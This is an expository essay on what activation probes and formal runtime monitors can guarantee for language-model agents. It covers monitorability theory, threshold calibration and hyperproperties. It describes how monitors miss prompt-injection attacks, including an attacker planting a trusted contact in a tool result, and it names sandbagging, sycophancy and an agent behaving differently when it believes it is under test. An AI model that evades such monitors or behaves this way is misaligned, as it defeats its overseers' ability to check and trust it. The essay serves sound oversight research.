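# What activation monitors can and cannot guarantee: runtime verification theory applied to language models

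## Activations, monitors and three kinds of guarantee

An activation monitor is a small program that runs alongside a language model. It reads activations, the internal numbers the model computes while it processes text, and raises an alarm or stops the model when those numbers look unsafe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind developed such monitors to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and that they now run in publicly used versions of its language model, Gemini.

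Runtime verification, an older field than activation monitoring, studies how to watch a system while it runs and decide whether its behaviour meets a precisely stated requirement. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematics to establish what programs do. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, traces the community of that name to a workshop founded in 2001. The field's theory establishes which requirements a monitor can check and what makes its output correct. Activation monitors come from machine learning, where quality is usually measured by a score on test data. Judging them by runtime verification's standard clarifies what a developer may conclude from an alarm or from the absence of one.

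### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which take a sequence of tokens and predict the next one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard account of how they compute this prediction.

For each token in the input, the model looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the form that *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses, each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position:

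- middle vector = old vector + attention(old vectors at this position and all earlier ones)
- new vector = middle vector + feed-forward(middle vector)

Attention moves information between positions. At position 7, it mixes in information from positions 1 to 7 only. The feed-forward step is a small network that works on one position at a time. Because the layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, researchers call the running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so a 60-layer model reading a 1,000-token email computes 60,000 activations.

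After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix that gives one number z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software around the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. If the tokens form a tool call, such as an instruction to send an email, other software carries it out.

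With the model's weights fixed, an activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, and randomness enters when the software samples the next token. Gao (2026) puts this in information-theoretic terms in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Let O be everything that went into the model, A an activation computed from it, and Y whether the behaviour is unsafe. Then I(Y; A | O) = 0, so the activation adds no information about Y for an observer who has O. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict Y at least as well from the text as from the activation.

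The activation also retains all the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that in a standard transformer, started from random weights and trained for any finite number of steps, different prompts produce different final activations at the last position with probability one. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models, and they wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from the activations of a single layer. The proof assumes smooth components, so it doesn't cover quantisation, which rounds the numbers to fewer bits and can give two prompts the same activations.

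So activations hold the same information as the text, in another form, and the case for reading them depends on cost and convenience. The cost argument is strong because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost, as Kramár and colleagues note. The convenience argument is less clear. One hope is that the original computation carries usable traces of why the model acted as it did, which a later reading of the transcript would miss. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models of 12 to 32 billion parameters. The monitors had to tell whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Some monitors read activations from the original run, while others read activations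 from a second pass over the same exchange after the researchers had reworded it, packed it into a single message or put an extra system prompt in front.

The monitors of the original run performed best in every setting, but beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The advantage was more noticeable on examples where rewording the prompt changed what the model did. The gain is real but small, and it gives little support to the idea that activations reveal information missing from the transcript.

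### From an activation to an alarm

The simplest activation monitor is the linear probe. Write x for an activation with d numbers. The probe has d weights of its own, w, and one further number, the bias b, and it computes a score:

s = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A sigmoid, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe raises an alarm if that value exceeds a threshold. For example, with a toy activation x = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid maps to about 0.82. The probe would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

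The weights come from labelled examples. Engineers collect harmful and harmless texts, run the model on them, store the activations from one layer (often a middle one), and let an optimiser adjust w and b until the scores separate the two sets as well as possible. Since a text has many tokens, they must also choose how to combine activations across positions. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, average the activations over the whole prompt. Averaging can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage in a long document, which is one reason Kramár and colleagues prefer designs that take a maximum over positions or short windows.

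Nobody in this procedure writes down the requirement that the probe is supposed to check. The labels stand in for it, and the probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups, whether or not that difference is the intended one.

The threshold matters as much as the weights. Lowering it raises the detection rate, the share of violating runs that the probe flags, and also the false alarm rate, the share of harmless runs that it flags. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator could afford. Gao gives a stark case from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to hijack tool-using agents. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 there. With its threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. (Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the zero deserves some caution,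 though two more cases could hardly have rescued the probe.)

### Checking the run that is happening

Suppose a company gives a language model access to its customer records, its mailbox and its calendar, and lets it work as an office agent. The company has four requirements:

- **R1.** The agent never sends a customer record to an outside address.
- **R2.** It eventually answers every request it accepts.
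- **R3.** It performs equally well whether or not it believes it is under test.
- **R4.** It never asserts what it internally represents as false.

Each execution of the agent produces a run, which is a sequence of events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) takes the events to be user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results. An operator with access to the model can also record activations. A property is the set of runs that meet a requirement, and a specification is a precise statement of a property. Bartocci and colleagues stress that the choice of events limits which properties anyone can describe. A log of tool calls with their contents and recipients provides most of what a specification of R1 needs. It doesn't help with R4, which needs activations and a definition of what it means for a model to represent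 something as false.

One way to check R1 is testing, in which engineers run the agent on a few hundred prepared tasks and look for leaks. Another is model checking, in which they build a mathematical model of the agent and have a program examine all of its runs. Model checking is infeasible to apply directly to a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) adds that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody has a formula for them.

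Runtime verification checks a run as it happens, so the company attaches a monitor to the deployed agent and examines each email as it goes out. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) explain that model checking has to show that all of a system's possible runs belong to the set that satisfies the property. Runtime verification has to show this for only one run, which is often far easier. It also needs no model of the system. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues for using it on language models because their internal reasoning is too opaque to verify before deployment. A clean record for today's runs doesn't prove that later runs will satisfy the property, but a monitor left in place can check those runs as they happen. Leucker and Schallhart accordingly describe the practice as "testing forever".

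At any moment the monitor has seen only a prefix, the part of the run so far, and it returns one of three verdicts. If no continuation could meet the requirement, the verdict is *violated*. If every continuation would meet it, the verdict is *satisfied*. In all other cases it is *inconclusive*. Once a customer record has gone to an outside address, R1 is violated whatever the agent does next. Before that, the verdict is inconclusive, even after ten thousand harmless emails, because the next one might leak a record. Some requirements never allow a conclusive verdict, and the theory of monitorability explains how to identify them.

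Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule close to R1 on recorded AgentDojo runs. The rule requires that anyone the agent emails has appeared as a contact in an earlier tool result. They wrote it in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, which an existing monitor, MonPoly, can check. On office tasks performed by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rule flagged 39.2% of the successful attacks and 10.9% of the harmless runs. A cruder rule that fired on every outgoing message or upload flagged 42.5% and 15.2%. Since even the crude rule missed more than half of the attacks, most of the missed attacks probably did their damage without sending anything out. A formal monitor can thus decide its formula correctly on every run and still be a mediocre detector of harm, because some attacks satisfy the formula and some harmless runs violate it.

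*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, nonetheless ranks runtime monitoring as the most mature way to verify language model agents and the only one with demonstrated use in production. The guarantees it found for runtime monitoring extend only one or a few steps ahead.

A probe partly fits this framework. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite run and yields a verdict, which can be a probability. They also want an ideal monitor to be impartial, meaning it declares a violation only when no continuation of the run could undo it, but training a probe does not ensure this.

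### What a guarantee covers and what would refute it

Safety claims differ in how many runs they cover and in whether they concern the agent ("no record ever leaves") or its monitor ("no alarm is ever false", the property called soundness). *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) ranks guarantees as universal, distributional and empirical. The NSF report similarly distinguishes worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and testing.

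A guarantee **for every run** fails if even one run, however contrived or improbable, breaks the requirement while the assumptions hold. Moon and Varshney show how an agent can have such a guarantee. They treat the language model as a source of arbitrary actions and assume nothing about its training or aims. They then give a machine-checked proof that the software between the model and the outside world lets through only the actions that a written policy permits. This method suits R1, provided that the policy can recognise a customer record and an outside address from the contents of the action. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the verified software, so it does not cover an email sent through some other channel. It does not cover truthfulness either, so it cannot guarantee R4.

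Classifiers trained on activations offer weaker guarantees. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which uses such a classifier to steer a model away from unsafe internal states, disclaims any worst-case guarantee about the text the model generates. This is because the training data are finite while the number of possible internal states is vast, and because later layers and token sampling can still produce unsafe text from a state that looks safe.

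A guarantee can cover **a stated share of runs drawn from a stated distribution**, such as "with 95% confidence, at most 5% of harmless runs like last month's will raise an alarm." *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) obtains such guarantees by choosing the threshold from data so that the error rate is controlled either on average or with high probability. The simplest version draws m harmless runs independently from the distribution and sets the threshold at their highest score. More than 5% of all harmless runs can score above that threshold only if all m draws came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has probability at most 0.95^m. This bound drops below 5% at m = 59, the minimum Gao gives. The calculation bounds only false alarms, so the same threshold may miss every leak.

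A large fresh sample from the stated distribution would refute such a guarantee if its error rate were clearly above the stated one, although 95% confidence allows one calibration in twenty to go wrong. A single false alarm would not be enough. If the runs start to come from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer applies, and the operator may not notice. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, thresholds meant for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. The NSF report warns that rare events can slip through even when the distribution stays the same, and for R1 all of the harm may come from one rare event.

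**Some guarantees are only measured on a test set.** "The probe flagged 92% of the leaks in these 1,000 recorded runs" describes past runs, and it is wrong only if the labels or the counting are wrong. Using it to predict future results requires assuming that future runs resemble the recorded ones. The 39.2% that Kekatos and colleagues measured is this kind of figure.

A safety classifier can have excellent test results and still have provable gaps. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examined classifiers built on three language models and mathematically identified regions of activation space where they fail, without writing any attack prompts. This does not establish whether real prompts ever produce activations in those regions. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B had the best test score, an AUROC of 0.9937, but was the hardest of the three to verify formally.

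Moon and Varshney put monitoring by interpretability, the study of a model's internals, in the empirical class. They put circuit breakers, models retrained so that harmful content disrupts their internal states, one step higher, in the distributional class. The empirical class seems too low for activation monitors. As the calculation with 59 runs shows, a probe with a properly calibrated threshold can have a distributional guarantee on its false alarms, as long as the deployed agent's work remains similar to the work its operators used to set the threshold.

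## Which properties a single run can settle

In the theory of monitorability, whether a monitor can ever reach a conclusive verdict depends only on the requirement and the events that make up a run. The theory's limits therefore apply both to a probe on activations and to a formula checked against tool calls.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

The standard theory treats a run as an infinite sequence of events, as if the system never stopped. Let P be a property and u a prefix of a run.

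- u is good if every infinite continuation of u belongs to P.
- u is bad if no infinite continuation of u belongs to P.
- u is ugly if no finite extension of u is good or bad.

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor credit the first two terms to Kupferman and Vardi and the third to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. They checked the theory with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

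The verdict is *satisfied* on a good prefix, *violated* on a bad one, and *inconclusive* on any other. The first two verdicts are final, since every extension of a good prefix is good and every extension of a bad one is bad. Some inconclusive verdicts can still change. For R1, the ban on sending customer records to outside addresses, a leak could still turn the prefix bad, so the operator has a reason to keep the monitor on. After an ugly prefix, the verdict stays inconclusive whatever happens later, so the operator may as well switch the monitor off.

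A program cannot work out the verdict on a compound requirement from the verdicts on its parts, as it could with ordinary truth values. It has to consider how the run could continue. Take the requirement "the agent eventually sends an email, or it eventually does something other than send an email". Before the first event, each half is inconclusive, but the whole is already satisfied because any first event will make one half true. For "the agent eventually sends an email, or it eventually opens the calendar", both halves are also inconclusive before the first event, and so is the whole.

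### Safety, co-safety and liveness

A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix. It is a co-safety property, which Amjad and colleagues call by the older name "guarantee property", if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. It is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, meaning that every prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies it.

R1 is a safety property because an email that leaks a record completes a bad prefix. "The agent eventually reports that its task is done" is a co-safety property because the report completes a good prefix. It is also a liveness property because an agent that has not yet reported may still do so. R2, which requires the agent to eventually answer every request it accepts, is a liveness property but not a co-safety property, because the agent can always accept another request and never answer it.

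Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent never leaks a record and eventually reports that its task is done" combines the safety property of never leaking with the liveness property of eventually reporting. A monitor can refute the safety property by catching a leak, but it can never refute the liveness property, because the report might still come later. Havelund and Peled note in *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* (2023) that practitioners commonly concentrate on safety properties, whose failures a monitor can always detect in finite time.

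### Which properties are monitorable

The usual definition of monitorability comes from Pnueli and Zaks, and later authors have read it in two ways. On the weak reading, a property is monitorable if at least one prefix is good or bad. On the strong reading, every prefix must have a finite extension that is good or bad, so there are no ugly prefixes. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart adopted the strong reading, and "monitorable" on its own is best kept for that sense.

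Some requirements pass the weak test but fail the strong one, such as "the agent's second action is a handover to a human, or it checks its mailbox infinitely often". If the second action is a handover, the verdict is *satisfied*. If it is anything else, the prefix is ugly and the monitor's verdict stays inconclusive for ever.

Every safety property P is monitorable, because every prefix u has a conclusive extension. If no continuation of u violates P, then u is already good. Otherwise some continuation w violates P, and by the definition of safety w has a bad prefix v. Since u and v are both prefixes of w, the longer of the two extends u, and it is bad because it begins with v. The same proof with good and bad exchanged shows that every co-safety property is monitorable.

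"Event a happens infinitely often" is not monitorable. After any prefix, a run can repeat a forever and satisfy the requirement, or repeat some other event forever and violate it. No prefix is therefore good or bad, so every prefix is ugly.

Some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties. One example is "The agent never leaks a record and eventually reports that its task is done." It is monitorable because a leak would turn any prefix bad. It is not a safety property, because an agent that works harmlessly forever without reporting violates it but has no bad prefix. It is not a co-safety property either, because an agent that has reported can still leak. Amjad and colleagues prove that joining finitely many monitorable properties with "and" or "or", or negating one, always gives a monitorable property. Joining infinitely many can give a property that is not monitorable.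 For example, "The agent makes at least i backups" is monitorable for each number i, but requiring it for every i means requiring infinitely many backups, which is not monitorable.

Monitorability guarantees that a verdict always remains possible, but not that one is likely, as another of their constructions shows. It takes the requirement "a happens infinitely often", which no finite prefix can settle, and adds "or an operator presses the red button". The new requirement is monitorable because pressing the button at any point satisfies it, whatever happens before or after. If nobody ever presses the button, the monitor never reaches a verdict.

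### Asking less of monitors

*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) starts with the assumption that a monitor bases each conclusive verdict on a finite prefix of the run and never retracts it. The paper then determines which properties have a monitor with a given guarantee. More properties qualify as the guarantee gets weaker, which produces a hierarchy.

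The weakest requirement for a monitor is soundness, which means that its conclusive verdicts are never wrong. Soundness is necessary but not enough to make a monitor useful, because a monitor that never gives a conclusive verdict is sound for every property.

The next requirement is that the monitor be informative, which means that it reaches a conclusive verdict on at least one run. This corresponds to the weak reading of Pnueli and Zaks. No correct monitor for "the agent fails only finitely often" is informative, because after any prefix the agent could fail forever, which would make acceptance wrong, or never fail again, which would make rejection wrong.

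Persistently informative monitors rank above this level because they can still reach a conclusive verdict whatever has happened so far. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, the longer version of the paper, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, matches persistently informative monitors with the strong reading.

A stricter requirement is that the monitor raise an alarm on every violating run. The properties with a sound monitor that does this are the safety properties. The co-safety properties are those with a sound monitor that confirms every satisfying run.

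Almost no properties allow a monitor to confirm every run that satisfies them and reject every run that violates them. In the setting that Aceto and colleagues use, a run may stop at any point, even before its first event. This empty run either satisfies the property or violates it, so the monitor must give its verdict before any event occurs. It can't retract that verdict, so it gives the same one on every run, and the property must therefore hold for all runs or none. When runs always continue, a few more properties qualify. Amjad and colleagues show that the qualifying properties are exactly those that are both safety and co-safety, such as "the agent's first tool call is a login".

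The right level depends on the monitor's purpose. According to Aceto and colleagues, a monitor guarding a critical component against untrusted input has to catch every violation, whereas a best-effort search for bugs can miss some. R1 needs the stricter level because strangers can write to the agent's mailbox. Since R1 is a safety property, the theory allows a sound monitor that catches every leak, but whether a company can build one depends on what its monitor can read.

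### R1 as an automaton

A monitor for R1 can be very simple. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) uses Moore machines as monitors. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives the next state for each event, and an output for each state.

For R1, suppose each tool call is labeled for whether it sends something to an outside address and whether its contents include a customer record. The machine has two states, *clean* and *leaked*. It starts in *clean*, where its output is *inconclusive*, and stays there until both are true of a call. That call moves it to *leaked*, where its output is *violated* and remains so whatever events follow.

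The second label is the difficult one, because somebody has to recognise a customer record in free text. A company that doesn't trust itself to do so could monitor a stricter rule: once the agent has opened a customer record, it sends nothing at all to outside addresses. This takes three states, *nothing opened*, *record opened* and *violated*, and no inspection of the emails' contents. The two monitors behave differently on the same run:

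| Event | Verdict on R1 | Verdict on the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens a customer's record | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 2. It emails the record to a colleague | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 3. It emails an outside supplier to propose a meeting | inconclusive | violated |
| 4. It emails the record to the supplier | violated | violated |
| 5. It asks the supplier to delete the last email | violated | violated |

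At event 3 the stricter monitor correctly reports that its rule has been broken, but no record has leaked, so as a leak detector it has raised a false alarm. It can also miss a leak. If the agent forwards a colleague's email that contains a record but never opens the customer database, the machine stays in *nothing opened* and the monitor raises no alarm.

The R1 monitor never outputs *satisfied* from events alone, but a model of the system can make that verdict possible. Bollig defines a monitor's verdict by what an observer can infer from the events and such a model. If the company's software has permanently removed the agent's access to every outgoing channel, no possible continuation contains a leak, and a monitor whose model includes this fact can correctly output *satisfied*.

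Event 4 also shows that a correct verdict can come too late to prevent a violation, since the monitor reaches the verdict *violated* only when the email leaks the record. To prevent the leak, the monitor must read the call before the software executes it, and the software must be able to block the call.

### R2, deadlines and runs that end

R2 has the form "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is an answer". Amjad and colleagues show that no prefix settles a requirement of this form, by much the same argument as for "infinitely often". After any prefix, even one in which a customer has waited a year, the agent might still answer every request, which would satisfy R2, or it might accept a request and never answer it, which would violate R2.

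With a deadline, R2 becomes a safety property. Suppose the agent must answer within three events. A request starts a countdown at 3, each event without an answer reduces it by one, and at 0 the verdict is *violated*. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, use such a countdown for traffic rules, one of which gives a simulated car 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to move off once the light is green and the road is clear. (The transition table they print allows one cycle more than the stated bound, which hardly matters at 100.)

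For an office agent, the same construction needs a separate countdown for each open request, because answering one customer does not answer another. The car needs only one countdown because moving off satisfies every pending obligation at once. The agent's log must also include clock ticks as events. The car's control cycles continue whether or not it moves, but tool calls stop when an agent crashes, and a deadline counted in tool calls would then never expire.

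Adding a deadline also changes the requirement, because an answer that comes one event late violates the new rule but still satisfies the old one. Somebody has to choose the deadline, since the word "eventually" doesn't specify one.

A maximum run length has a similar effect. If the software stops every run after N events, any request still open after event N violates R2. If one event can answer at most one request, an agent with three open requests and two events left has already violated R2.

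Every run of a language model ends, because the model finishes its output, fills its context window (the most text it can process at once) or uses up its budget. If each run ends with a visible final event, that event settles every property, because the whole run is then available for inspection. Formally, every property of such runs is both a safety property and a co-safety property, so monitorability no longer distinguishes between properties.

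R1 and R2 still differ in whether the verdict comes in time to be useful. The theory of infinite runs remains a good guide because it shows which verdicts can come before the run ends. The verdict on R1 comes at the offending call, while the verdict on R2, without a deadline or a length limit, comes only when the run closes. A late verdict on R2 may do little damage because a person can still answer the customer, but if the verdict on R1 is late, a stranger already has the record.

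The operator also has to decide where a run ends. Suppose an agent works for months in daily sessions, passing notes from one to the next. If each session is a run, a request left open overnight violates R2. If the whole deployment is one run, the operator may have to wait months for a verdict.

Aceto and colleagues use a setting between these extremes, in which a run may end or continue forever. They prefer it because it does not assume that a system never stalls. Amjad and colleagues conjecture that fewer properties are monitorable in this setting in general, since a monitor cannot count on seeing another event.

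An operator who can't wait for the run to end can use provisional verdicts. Amjad and colleagues describe a four-valued logic by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart that replaces *inconclusive* with *presumably satisfied* or *presumably violated*, depending on whether the requirement would hold if the run stopped now. For R2, the verdict is *presumably violated* while a request is open and *presumably satisfied* once the agent has answered. These verdicts are available immediately but aren't guaranteed to be sound. A probe's score for a half-written reply is similarly provisional, because later tokens can lower it again.

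A requirement that no monitor can settle may still be provable. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write their whole plan as a restricted Python program before they call any tool. The system turns the plan into a finite-state machine and runs a model checker over all its paths. It can therefore check that every incident ticket the agent opens will eventually be closed, a requirement with the same form as R2. If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path and the agent revises its plan. The system may reject some safe plans because it treats the number of times a loop repeats as unknown. The method also needs the plan in advance, whereas many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one.

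### Eight or nine requirements, classified

The table below applies these definitions to requirements on language models. It treats runs as unbounded and gives the earliest point at which a conclusive verdict is possible.

| Requirement | Kind of property | Earliest conclusive verdict |
|---|---|---|
| R1: the agent never sends a customer record to an outside address | Safety | *Violated*, at the call that sends the record |
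| The agent never cuts a computer off from the network without approval (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues) | Safety | *Violated*, at the call that cuts it off |
| A check of the output immediately follows every tool call (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*) | Safety | *Violated*, one event after the call |
| The agent eventually reports that its task is done | Co-safety and liveness | *Satisfied*, at the report |
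| The agent never leaks a record and eventually reports that its task is done | Monitorable, but neither safety nor co-safety | *Violated*, at a leak |
| R2: the agent eventually answers every request it accepts | Liveness, not monitorable | None |
| R2 with a deadline | Safety | *Violated*, when the deadline passes |
| R3: the agent performs equally well whether or not it believes it is under test | Hyperproperty, a requirement on a set of runs | None from a single run |
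| R4: the agent never asserts what it internally represents as false | Safety, given activations and a definition of "represents as false" | *Violated*, at the assertion |

The formal rules that researchers write for language models are mostly safety properties. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) includes the rule that an agent must authenticate a user before it opens sensitive data. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions over several turns of a dialogue. It describes each violation as a pattern of facts within one turn or across several. Once the pattern has occurred, later turns cannot undo the violation, so the absence of the pattern is a safety property.

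The classification depends only on a requirement's form. R4 has the same form as R1, so a monitor could settle it just as quickly if R4's terms were as easy to define.

### TemporalGuard and ProbGuard

TemporalGuard, a system by Cohen and colleagues, applies runtime verification to conversations. According to *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), the system treats a conversation as a run. It translates each message into atomic propositions, simple statements that are true or false of that message. It then checks these against policies in past-time temporal logic, whose formulas refer only to the present and the past.

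A policy of this kind might require the user to prove their identity before the assistant gives out account details. When the assistant's message arrives, everything the policy refers to has already happened, so the monitor can decide immediately whether the message breaks the policy. The requirement that no message ever breaks it is a safety property.

TemporalGuard's verdict therefore depends on the translation. If the translator wrongly labels a message as proof of identity, TemporalGuard will treat a forbidden disclosure as allowed, even though it applies the logic correctly. SpecGuard relies on a similar step, with propositions for the user's message, the model's reply and the earlier dialogue. Its alarms list the turns and propositions that triggered them, so a person can at least check the labels.

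Labelling errors are more serious because conclusive verdicts are final. Suppose a policy forbids a certain kind of message and the translator wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one message in a conversation of 50 harmless ones is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A single error makes the monitor return the verdict *violated*, which it never withdraws.

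The logical step after the labels is more reliable. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) evaluates its formulas by progression, rewriting each formula after every event into what the rest of the run must satisfy. "Always p" stays "always p" if p holds now and becomes "false" if it does not. Progression lets an operator add or remove a rule without building a new automaton. Amjad and colleagues prove that progression gives exactly the right three-valued verdicts, as long as the program detects every formula that has become trivially true or false. Fast implementations detect only some of these formulas, so their verdicts can come late.

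Attackers can also interfere with the events. Kekatos and colleagues warn that richer policies depend on parts of the log that an attacker can write. For example, their rule on email recipients treats contacts from earlier tool results as trusted, so an attacker who can plant text in a tool result could try to plant a contact there.

Wang, Wei and colleagues built ProbGuard to warn of violations before they happen. A monitor that reports only bad prefixes cannot do this, because a prefix becomes bad only when the violation is unavoidable. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The robot breaks no rule when it walks out to fetch a parcel, but the risk of a violation grows with every minute it is away.

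ProbGuard works in stages:

1. Experts write a list of yes-or-no predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". The answers at any moment form an abstract state, and the experts mark some states as unsafe.
2. The system counts how often recorded runs move from one abstract state to another. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, which gives a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one.
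3. During a new run, ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the system will never reach an unsafe state. If this falls below a threshold, it intervenes. In one illustration the probability is 0.86 and the threshold 0.9, so it adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

Such warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in household agents driven by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the agents still completed 80% as many tasks as they did without a monitor. A stricter setting that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished.

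In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned before every violation in seven scenarios, but how early it warned depended heavily on the threshold. Before one collision, it warned 0.34 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.3 and almost 24 seconds ahead at 0.7. The scenarios came from a generator of traffic violations, so detecting all of them does not show how the monitor behaves on ordinary drives.

ProbGuard's alarm is a prediction, which it can make before the prefix is bad, so the run may still turn out to be safe. The alarm's correctness depends on the predicates. If none of them records how long the robot has been away, the chain cannot distinguish one minute from nine. It also depends on how closely the recorded runs resemble the new one, because ProbGuard does not update the chain during operation. Wang and colleagues prove that, given enough recorded runs, the calculated probability will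 be close to the true one with a stated confidence. They used 30 runs per scenario for the driving tests, which they describe as well below what the theorem requires. Finally, correctness depends on the threshold, which an operator must choose by weighing early warnings against needless interruptions.

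## Properties that can only be judged by comparing runs

R3 requires the office agent to perform equally well whether or not it believes it is under test. Suppose a log shows the agent adding up an invoice and getting the total wrong. This log could come from an agent that always makes this mistake, which satisfies R3, or from one that makes it only when it believes it is under test, which violates R3. Reading more of the log wouldn't tell us which agent produced it, because the two differ in what they would do in some other run.

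### Hyperproperties and 2-safety

A property is a set of runs. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all runs the system can produce is one of those sets.

In *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013), the counterpart of a bad prefix is a finite set of prefixes that no system satisfying the requirement could produce, and every violation of a safety hyperproperty contains such a set. If k prefixes are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is k-safety, and ordinary safety is the case k = 1. According to *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012), k-safety first drew attention when researchers noticed that noninterference, a secrecy requirement, is 2-safety but not 1-safety.

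In its simplest form, noninterference requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, even if their secret inputs differ. For the office agent, let customer A's question be the public input and customer B's file the secret one. If A asks the same question in two runs, and the agent offers a 5% discount when B's file shows a large order but 10% when it doesn't, the two runs together violate noninterference, although each offer looks ordinary on its own. R1 doesn't cover this, because A never receives any of B's records.

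Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, places several familiar worries about language models in the same class:

| Requirement | What changes between the two runs | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| R3 | Signs that the agent is under test | The quality of its work |
| No sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | The model's reason to score low | The score |
| No sycophancy | The opinion that the user voices | The model's verdict |
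| No leakage between users | Another user's data | The reply |

Self-composition, a standard construction, reduces k-safety to ordinary safety. For k = 2, it runs two copies of the system side by side and treats the pair as one run, so a violation becomes a bad prefix of that combined run. An ordinary monitor can then check the requirement, provided someone runs the second copy.

### Requirements that no number of runs can refute

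A monitor for a hyperproperty observes a finite set of unfinished runs, which can grow as the runs get longer or as new runs join them. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) starts from a definition of monitorability that allows for both kinds of growth. Under this definition, every such set must have a finite extension that settles the verdict.

One of the paper's examples requires all runs to have an event *a* in the same positions. If one run has *a* in positions 1 and 4 and another has it in positions 1, 2 and 5, the two runs prove a violation. No collection of runs proves satisfaction, since the next run might have *a* in different positions. The paper then changes the requirement so that every run needs only some other run with *a* in the same positions. Now a monitor can't prove a violation either, because a matching run may appear later.

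Requirements of this second form matter for language models because the software samples tokens at random. Simple noninterference counts any difference in output as interference, so a model violates it just by rewording a reply. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) describes a more tolerant version, generalized noninterference. For any two runs, it requires a third that has the public inputs and outputs of the first and the secret inputs of the second. Any reply customer A receives must also have been possible with a different file for B. Generalized noninterference is not a k-safety property for any k.

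Stucki and colleagues prove a theorem about requirements of the form "for every run there is a run such that F holds between them at every step", where F is a relation between the current events of the two runs. Such a requirement is non-monitorable if and only if F meets two conditions:

- F is non-reflexive, meaning that for some event v, F(v, v) is false.
- F is serial, meaning that every event v has some event v′ for which F(v, v′) is true.

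For example, suppose each event is a yes or a no, and the property requires that for every run there is another run that gives the opposite answer at every step. F then holds between yes and no. Neither answer is its own opposite, and each has an opposite, so both conditions hold.

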